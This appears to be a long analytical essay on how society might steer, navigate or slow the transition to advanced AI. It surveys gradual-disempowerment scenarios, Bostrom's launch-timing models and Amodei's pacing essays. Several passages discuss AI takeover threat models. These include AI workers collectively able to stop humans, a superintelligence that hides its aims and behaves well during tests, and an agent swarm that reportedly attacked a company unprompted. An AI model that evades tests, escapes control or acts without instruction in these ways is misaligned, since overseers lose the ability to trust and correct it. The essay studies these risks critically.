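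Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is wrong, but their demands for reform are misdirected, and educated observers cannot agree whether the new institutions are any worse than corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Eventually, human intentions have little effect on where society goes.

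In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he explained why people could not go back. Once they have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers together are powerful enough to stop them.

One commenter on Christiano's post replied that people would notice crude tricks. A system told to reduce crime might lengthen the form for reporting it, but officials would catch and correct many such tricks before the system found one they could not see. This is reassuring about the early stages, but each correction removes only the tricks that people can detect.

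Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought the slow stage was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what people want, would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the manipulation, and that if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose the rest of their power. Christiano had already granted that his account was misleading about time, since the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. He also wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

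### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But the paper gives more weight to the less visible fact that none of these systems can run without people.

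In the United States, consumer spending amounts to about 70% of GDP and payment for labour to about 60%. People mostly have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, people lose the income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, which looks like good news, but then collapse before automation is complete.

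States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Over the centuries this gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Countries that live on oil revenue give some indication of what happens when the need is weaker, because their governments can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated its police would have even less reason to listen to its citizens, and less to fear from a protest or from an officer who refuses an order.

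Ideas have also depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep a harmful one going without human believers. As an early, mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

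These systems may not keep one another in check, even if the state makes up for lost wages. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, but they now rely on the government's payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. This makes it riskier for them to vote for the opposition and easier for the government to ignore those who do.

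In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the more severe outcome, the economy booms but people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

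The scenario combines several kinds of drift. Side effects accumulate in each system, competition puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and selection removes those who hold back anyway. The proposed remedies include tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since people have a strong reason to evade costly limits. They say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing this outcome.

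Much of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Some cases fit this claim badly. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. A defender could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's work, and that Norway had strong institutions before the oil came. The second answer weakens the argument somewhat, because it means that laws and habits can protect people's influence long after a state stops depending on their taxes.

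Shulman's objection to Christiano also applies here. People with loyal, highly capable AI advisers could ask them whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Good advice would fix inattention and might prevent some of the side effects. It would not free a firm from a competitive trap, although AI advisers might help rival firms or governments negotiate an agreement that would.

### Hanson on history without anyone in charge

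The economist Robin Hanson thinks no one has ever been in charge of long-run change. Nobody decided that foragers should become farmers, or that farmers should move to factory towns. Groups that took up the new way of life grew, and others copied them or were displaced. *The Choice Transition* treats this lack of control as something that might end. If Hanson is right about the past, AI could still take away the influence people have over their own lives and governments, but it could not take away collective control over history, because people never had it.

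Hanson applied this logic to the future in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of uploaded minds (software copies of human brains). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, competition fills that economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, and these copies work too fast for anyone else to compete.

In later essays, Hanson worries that selection among cultures has become too weak. He calls the problem cultural drift, by analogy with biology, where drift is random change that selection does not correct. For most of history there were many small cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those whose customs served them badly. Now a few large cultures share many of their values, and peace and wealth allow them to keep harmful customs for generations. His main example is the fall in birth rates. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Hanson concludes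 that cultural drift risks catastrophic, though not necessarily existential, harm.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose a competition with machines, while Hanson fears that values will drift because nothing tests them. More competition among cultures might help with Hanson's problem, but it would worsen the other one by pushing each culture to hand more of its work to AI.

### Whether "drift" hides decisions

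The claim that nobody chose an outcome is convenient for anyone who did choose it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, as technologically deterministic. He points out that a small group of corporations controls leading AI research, backed by banks, investors and government agencies, and that the American and Chinese governments promote AI partly for military reasons. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People also decide to develop the technology, and sometimes they pay others to do it.

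The language of risk analysis can obscure the people whose decisions produce an outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and lists "AI displaces human labour" as one event on its pathway. That wording omits the manager who dismisses the workers on a particular date, with a budget to meet.

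Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people make these decisions. They mention companies that resist regulation for the sake of future profits and states that compete for strategic advantage. But they argue that a different manager would face the same incentives. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if each party can act otherwise for a time.

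Whether "drift" is the better description depends on how many people could have acted differently and what they would have given up by doing so. It is a poor word if three companies train the most capable systems, because each company's decision matters a great deal. It fits better if a million employers each replace a few workers, because naming them all would explain very little. The transition to advanced AI includes both kinds of decision, so a writer who calls all of it drift excuses the three companies along with the million employers.

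Jedlička also objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that the feedback in them always makes the danger worse. But people organise against changes they dislike, and they also react to predictions. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose their influence to AI may act before it happens, and the resulting conflict could redirect the whole process. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break, which the expectation of advanced AI would cause before the technology arrives.

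This is partly unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answers that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. It also proposes regulation and cultural norms that would hold AI back, but doesn't work out how likely people are to adopt them. Jedlička is right that this leaves a gap. Opposition makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, though it can delay or redirect a change without stopping it.

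### Whether unplanned change goes well

A lack of planning is often harmless. Nobody designed the English language or the chain of farmers, shippers and baristas that supplies a city with coffee. Even Karnofsky, who favours steering, thinks unplanned growth has served most people well so far. Defenders of spontaneous order can fairly ask why the next unplanned change should turn out worse.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that technology has usually improved human welfare, but they think this was because states and economies needed people, and that AI will remove that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people remained necessary for the rest, so a state or an economy that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down. If AI systems can do nearly everything, that failure no longer causes a breakdown, and technology's good record so far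 is weak evidence about its future effects.

The reply works only if their explanation for the good record is right, and that explanation is hard to test because, as they say themselves, nobody has seen a society that does not need human work. The record could instead be due to the spread of science, law and political rights, which might keep helping people after their labour has lost its value. The historical comparisons are suggestive at best. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that owning shares in AI companies might not keep people influential for long. An optimist could reply that the aristocrats lost their dominance but kept their right to vote and their ability to buy food.

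Labour's share of income would be more informative in this dispute than higher wages over the next few years, which both sides can expect. The share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for more than a century, but it gradually falls toward zero in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

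## Navigating: getting through a dangerous passage under uncertainty

Navigating requires less than steering because the aim is only to get past the danger with most choices still open. Steering requires knowing which destination we want, and the record of long-range foresight gives only modest grounds for confidence that we can know this.

Two hypothetical labour ministers both expect AI to take over much office work. The first wants her country to have a three-day working week by 2050, with taxes on AI companies making up the lost wages, and she judges each new law by whether it brings that closer. The second, in another country, has no specific goal for 2050. He asks for monthly figures on who is losing work, a power to slow dismissals, and a date on which parliament must renew that power or let it lapse. The first minister is steering and the second is navigating. Her approach may lead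 to a better outcome, but he will find out sooner if his is wrong.

### The helmsman's corrections

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener used the helmsman as a model for all kinds of control. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek *kybernētēs*, meaning "steersman". The English word "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener counted ships' steering engines among the earliest and best-developed machines that use feedback.

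Feedback means the results of one action shape the next. A helmsman sees the bow pointing 10 degrees to the right of his course, turns the wheel left, watches the bow come round and eases off. He doesn't need to know whether wind, current or his own carelessness caused the error, or to predict the next gust.

Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose each compass reading reaches the helmsman a minute late, and every minute he corrects by the full error he reads. The ship starts 10 degrees off to the right. His first correction puts it on course, but the next reading still shows 10 degrees, so he turns again and ends up 10 degrees off to the left. The ship will keep swinging from side to side as long as he uses this method. If he corrects by only half of what he reads, the errors from minute to minute are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0 degrees, and they soon become too small to matter.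 Wiener compared such swings to the tremor of patients with certain brain injuries, who overshoot when they reach for a pencil.

A legislature that responds to each AI accident with a sweeping law three years later is like the first helmsman. Small, frequent corrections work better when information arrives late, and faster information allows larger ones.

The crew also has to survive its errors to learn from them, as it can after brushing a sandbank but not after splitting the hull on a reef. Sailors therefore used a weighted line to measure the depth before the water became dangerous. Tests before release, small trial releases and reports of near misses could give similar warnings about AI, provided that small problems appear before serious ones.

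The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In 2025, when he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, he compared developing advanced AI to driving up a new, unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with loved ones in the car. The road has no signposts or guardrails. There may be a great prize at the top, but there are steep drops on both sides. Bengio thinks competition pushes companies and countries to speed up anyway.

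His image of a road makes caution seem more natural than a sea passage does. A driver who cannot see can brake and stay put, but a boat in a current keeps moving even with its engine off. The driver also loves the passengers, so nobody would think of weighing their lives against an early arrival.

### "Navigating" in the names of funds and missions

Some organisations that work on the transition have adopted the word "navigate". Forethought, an Oxford research nonprofit, says in *About us* that it studies "how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". Its researchers expect a century's worth of technical progress within years once AI can replace human researchers. The challenges they list include controlling the systems, sharing the wealth and deciding what rights digital minds should have. They want to reach really good futures as well as avoid catastrophe,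 which is a broader aim than getting through the passage safely. In *Careers*, Forethought says that society is not prepared for the transition.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Karnofsky helped to run when it was called Open Philanthropy, has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. George Rosenfeld, who helps to oversee this fund and another called Biosecurity, wrote *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) to tell his family and friends why the current trajectory worries him. The funds' names suggest different attitudes to the two dangers. People who work on biosecurity mostly try to prevent a pandemic, while people who navigate transformative AI expect to go through it.

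The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) says more plainly that it wants to help make "advanced AI go well". A year earlier, its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) described the aim as helping the transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well. The method has much in common with navigating, though 80,000 Hours doesn't use the word. It tries to keep people informed so that they can adjust their plans as the world changes, and it promises to change its own focus if it stops believing that AI is the most pressing problem. It thinks work on AI is tractable now because laws, norms and institutions are still forming, so small corrections may have large effects.

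Phrases like these let people with different politics work together. A socialist and a libertarian can both want the transition to go well without saying what the world should look like afterwards. But an applicant who thinks the transition should not happen will object to the fund's name, because it presupposes the transition.

### Directions without a destination

A navigator without a destination still needs a way to tell a good turn from a bad one. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposes recommending directions of change instead of a destination. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, brought the dangers of superintelligent AI to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

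Bostrom and colleagues call their method a vector field approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map does to show wind. Here the points are political views and the arrows are changes that superintelligence would give people reason to make. In their example, someone who gives economic equality a weight *X* under present conditions should give it the weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under the special conditions *Y* that superintelligence would bring. The function might add a fixed amount for everyone, or it might change which kinds of inequality matter. Bostrom and colleagues say the method would be useless if the function followed no pattern and every ideology needed its own answer.

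International cooperation shows how the method could work. One government might dislike treaties and want only ten, while another wants a hundred. If both learn that superintelligence could help someone discover a cheap device capable of destroying humanity, each has a reason to want more cooperation. The first might now want fifteen treaties and the second a hundred and thirty. They can then sign a treaty that both now want without agreeing on an ideal world order.

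The arrows are less neutral than they look. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the danger of failed cooperation could also justify favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage it could use to stabilise the world. The government that dislikes treaties might find that outcome much worse than the risk of failed cooperation. Even when everyone agrees on a direction, the method does not settle how far to go or what to sacrifice.

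The philosopher William MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, proposes aiming for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, from the Latin *via*, a road. Viatopia is a state of the world from which people could still reach many very good futures, including some nobody has thought of yet, whereas a utopia is a finished good society. MacAskill suggests it would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and thoughtful ways of making large decisions. A family fleeing a war uses similar reasoning when it packs passports, savings and school certificates before it knows where it will settle.

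Keeping options open suits people who are unsure what they want. It appeals less to someone who is sure that one option, such as creating digital minds that can suffer, is terrible and wants to rule it out now. It also takes time, and some people do not have long to live. Bostrom and colleagues had already noticed this conflict. They wanted civilisation to reach its full potential eventually, but also soon enough for people alive today to benefit, and they left the balance between the two to each person's values.

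### Bostrom's timing model

Six years later, Bostrom (2026) took up the second aim alone in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He prefers to compare the launch to surgery on a heart patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases, including ageing, that kill most of them.

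His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

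(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 20% risk, launching gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years, compared with 40 without it. Even at a 90% risk it gives 140 expected years, though there is a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately. These results depend mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

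Nobody has to choose between now and never, however. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a steady percentage each year, while people go on dying. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which research lowers it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

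*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln [*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or immediately if that figure is negative. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Beyond that point they lose more by dying during the delay than they gain from a safer launch.

If a launch would carry a 50% risk today and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the acceptable risk is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about 21% of people in this model die before the launch. The next table gives results from the same formula for other values.

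| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk today is 20% | Wait if risk today is 50% | Wait if risk today is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast and nearly pointless if it is very slow.

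Bostrom calculates that the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each further year into the future, because distant centuries of life then lose most of their value. The wait falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, and lengthens again if people dislike gambling with their lives.

The constant death rate has a larger effect than any of these refinements. A rate of 2.5% a year implies about 200 million deaths annually, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The average person has 40 years left because death rates are low for most people now and climb as they age. Fewer people would therefore die in the early years of waiting than in the model. Using today's actual death rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk in the 10% row from 19% to about 6%. The acceptable risk would rise again as the people now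 alive grew older, but the wait would be considerably longer than 9.4 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's earlier models assume that AGI could be launched at any time. His later models separate the years before anyone can build AGI from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace in the first period, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI to study, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year. After that he expects it to slow, because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

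In this example, which uses invented figures, waiting is useful only once AGI exists. Suppose the risk is 30% and research before AGI cuts it by 5% a year. A delay of 18 months then lowers the risk to about 28%. If AGI already exists, research might cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for six months and 25% a year for the next twelve, so the same delay lowers it from 30% to about 12%. After that, progress falls back to 5% a year. The acceptable risk at that rate is 32%, so launching at once is the better choice under the model.

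Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, he finds it best to hurry through the early years to reach the period when each month adds more safety. He doubts that a decision-maker could do much to change how long the early years last, since technical difficulty and competition largely determine this.

In another version of the model, he drops the assumption that the crew knows how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the remaining risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. These tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems. If the crew's system is equally likely to carry an 80% risk or a 5% risk, a single pass lowers the probability that it carries the higher one from 50% to 17%. The tests are poor at distinguishing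 a 20% risk from a 10% one, because both systems usually pass. The best plan therefore doesn't fix a launch date in advance. The crew launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, as Wiener's helmsman would.

The harbor in Bostrom's slogan offers less shelter than a real one. He expects that if death rates shift sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will probably rise, for instance through new bioweapons or a major war. The leading developer could use its lead for extra precautions, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, far short of the 18 months in the example. He also lists many ways a wider pause could go wrong, such as secret projects, military control or a ban that nobody ever lifts, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself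 support any particular policy.

### Who is on the operating table

All these results count only the interests of people now alive, as Bostrom says in the title and opening pages. He calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one that also counts everyone who might be born later. According to his earlier work, an impersonal view can justify very long delays, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

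A small concern for future generations greatly changes the answer. One reader of the paper tried a version in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In the case with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, this delays the launch from 9.4 years to 19.6 and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper shocking, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most. He objects that it leaves out future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that it measures how long and how well people live while mostly ignoring what they want. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He anticipates the reply that people are confused about their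 own interests and considers it paternalistic.

Bostrom has answered similar criticism from other readers. He says the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethics, not that it is correct, so it is worth working out what follows from that part alone, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He adds that governments spend far more on people alive today than on nuclear waste or climate change, and so come closer to his assumption than to equal concern for every possible future person. But caring less about later generations is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any, as the example above shows.

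He also replies that the paper does consider love for other people. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This reply covers affection between living people, but not a wish for humanity to continue or for the world to remain understandable to its inhabitants.

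The objection about consent is harder for Bostrom to answer. A surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still needs the patient's consent, and the patient may refuse even if refusing is fatal. One reader complained that in Bostrom's comparison, a social planner schedules the surgery without regard to the patient's wishes. Häggström says that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

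A supporter of early launch could point out that the dying have not consented to a delay either. Both courses impose risks that some people would have refused. That is a reason to ask more people, but it doesn't explain why launching, rather than delaying, should need no permission.

The surgery comparison also involves a single patient, whereas launching advanced AI would affect everyone at once. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, sick and poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. By his formula, with 10% yearly progress in safety, someone who has a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk falls below about 48%. By contrast, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes to give everybody, so waiting over the next few years would barely reduce her life expectancy.

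Häggström's last complaint concerns how people will use the paper. Its defenders can tell a critic who calls its advice reckless that it is only a calculation from one point of view, but a reader in a hurry will remember the surgery, the harbour and the slogan rather than the dozens of pages on the calculation and its limits. Häggström worries in particular that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Häggström also criticises.

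### Whether the passage must be made

Writers who describe the AI transition as navigation rarely discuss whether to undertake it, because they assume the dangerous period has already begun. Bostrom does discuss this, and makes the most developed argument for going ahead. He argues that forgoing advanced AI isn't safe, because everyone now alive would then eventually die.

That shows what is wrong with staying under present conditions for ever, but not that superintelligence is the only way to change them. If medicine without superintelligence cut the death rate by 90%, the 9.4-year wait in the earlier example would grow to about 32 years. Bostrom accepts the principle and says that confidence in an approaching breakthrough against ageing could justify delaying the launch for decades. Critics of the paper objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Without an estimate,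 the 40 years in his formula rest on a guess that medicine will stay about as good as it is now.

Even firm opponents of the transition to advanced AI sometimes speak as if it must happen one day. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest first creating a team of genetically enhanced geniuses to help the planet through the transition. The word "navigating" can describe a transition made now or one made in a hundred years with more capable people guiding it, though the two are quite different.

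### Reefs that the crew builds

The framing's second assumption is that the danger exists whatever people do, as a reef is there whether or not a ship sails. But 80,000 Hours gives examples such as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and biological weapons made with AI's help. None of these exists until someone trains the system, gives it access to factories or weapons, or uses it against other people. A crew can only go round a reef, but a company that fears its next model will seek power can also decide not to train it.

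In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener described two devils that a person might struggle against. One is disorder in nature, which may be hard to understand but never changes its methods to defeat anyone. The other is an opponent who bluffs and adapts. Reefs and fog are dangers of the first kind, but an advanced AI system might be the second, like a rival company. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its intelligence and its aims. Bostrom's tests assume that a dangerous system fails in proportion to its danger, just as a sounding line measures less in shallower water. If the system can recognise a test and behave well during it, a long run of passes is much weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic implies.

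Treating the danger as part of the sea also distorts the timing model. The model takes the rate at which research lowers the risk as given, like the speed of a current, but people set that rate when they decide how many researchers to hire and how much access to give them. Suppose a race leads companies to neglect safety, so that the risk falls by 1% a year instead of 10%. With a 50% risk today, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to zero, which makes neglect a reason to launch immediately. If the companies restored the safety work and then waited, life expectancy in the model would rise from 700 years to about 910, but asking only when to launch leaves that option out.

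Some of the danger is outside anyone's control. The difficulty of giving a machine reliable goals may be a fact about minds and mathematics that no government can change. A single company, or a country with no AI industry, also can't change most of what others do. For the government of Uruguay, the race between American and Chinese laboratories might as well be weather, but each laboratory in that race helps create the conditions the others face.

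## Inevitability: whether AI development can be stopped or slowed

People who run the leading AI companies often say they cannot stop the race they are in. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called technical progress inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop, but he said people could still change the order in which they built things, the uses they chose and the way they introduced AI to society.

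### From a bus to a treacherous road

Nine months later, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage. Adolescence conveys inevitability even better than a bus does, because people can't choose whether to grow up or control a growth spurt. The metaphor leaves open whether the adolescent survives. Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but he thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable.

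By June 2026 Amodei was comparing AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft, so the comparison allowed for stopping a particular model, but not the whole industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in September to pace AI progress, which means deliberately limiting its speed without ending it. Two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within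 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) combined steering and navigating in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that at the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" people need to steer and also to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

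Amodei attributes his new position to changed circumstances. He argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares looking for dangerous behaviour in the weak models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but considers today's models well worth studying. His argument explains why slowing down became useful, but not how it became possible. In January he had ruled out substantial slowing, and in September he hoped for an extra year or two.

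Amodei's three reasons also concern whether a stop would be good much more than whether it is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only if America or Anthropic pauses alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by every relevant party. If Amodei would not, his case against stopping rests on the benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief, or of how Amodei would discover that it was wrong.

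### The argument in steps

The claim that people can steer AI but not stop it depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Many actors are able to build advanced AI.
2. If one of them holds back, another takes the lead and builds it anyway.
3. They cannot coordinate so that all of them hold back together.

If all three are true, only the direction of development is open to choice.

How many actors can build a technology depends on what building it requires. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit strong cryptography, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls. It had largely given up by 2000, because a programmer with a laptop could write the software and anyone could copy it. Training a leading AI model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Amodei himself relies on this bottleneck in the essay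 with the bus, where he argued that well-enforced chip export controls could give America a one- or two-year lead over China. If one government can hold back another country's AI industry for that long, the forces behind AI progress are not too powerful for governments to resist. The bottleneck may not last, though, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and a thief can copy a finished model almost as easily as encryption software.

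The fear of losing the lead is better supported. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it waits six weeks and ends up three months behind if it waits six months.

But companies can also influence each other for the better. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a race to the top, assumes that rivals copy good behaviour. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and OpenAI followed, though Mowshowitz thinks neither has fully kept its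 promise. Restraint could spread in the same way, but giving up months of progress is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than giving evaluators access.

Coordination has failed in some industries and worked in others. Homeland Security News Wire contrasts the scientists at Asilomar, who restrained themselves, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and concludes that commercial rivals rarely hold back. Regulators did stop Boeing, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the plane in March 2019, and American passengers did not fly on it again until the end of 2020.

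There is no such authority between countries. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, like the SALT treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He considers it barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Satellites could count missile silos and can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

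The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a single company cannot end the development of advanced AI by withdrawing from it. Whether several governments could together stop it, and how much they could slow it, are separate questions.

### Changing the order without delaying anything

In April 2025, Amodei argued that nobody could stop AI progress, but that people could change the order in which developments happened. Above all, he wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to mature before very powerful AI arrived. He expected interpretability, on its current path, to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

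Suppose interpretability would arrive in 2032 and powerful AI in 2027. To reverse the order by acceleration alone, interpretability researchers would have to do seven years of work in two, or work three and a half times as fast. If they only doubled their speed, they would finish in the second half of 2028, more than a year too late. If powerful AI were only delayed by two years, it would still arrive three years before interpretability, but the delay and the doubled speed together would be enough.

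Amodei's essay allowed for some delay, but only by those who were well ahead. He suggested that democracies could "spend" part of a lead over China on putting interpretability on a firmer footing before they went further.

Speeding up one technology does not always slow another. A donor who funds interpretability research at a university may take nothing from a company's training runs. But within a company, projects compete for scarce skilled staff and chips. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. Such transfers are a small-scale form of differential technological development, speeding up protective work partly by slowing the rest.

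Changing the order in which technologies arrive therefore requires some power to delay, unless the protective technology is already close enough that extra funding would let it catch up. The delay need not be permanent, but anyone who claims to be able to impose one cannot also say that nobody can control the speed of progress.

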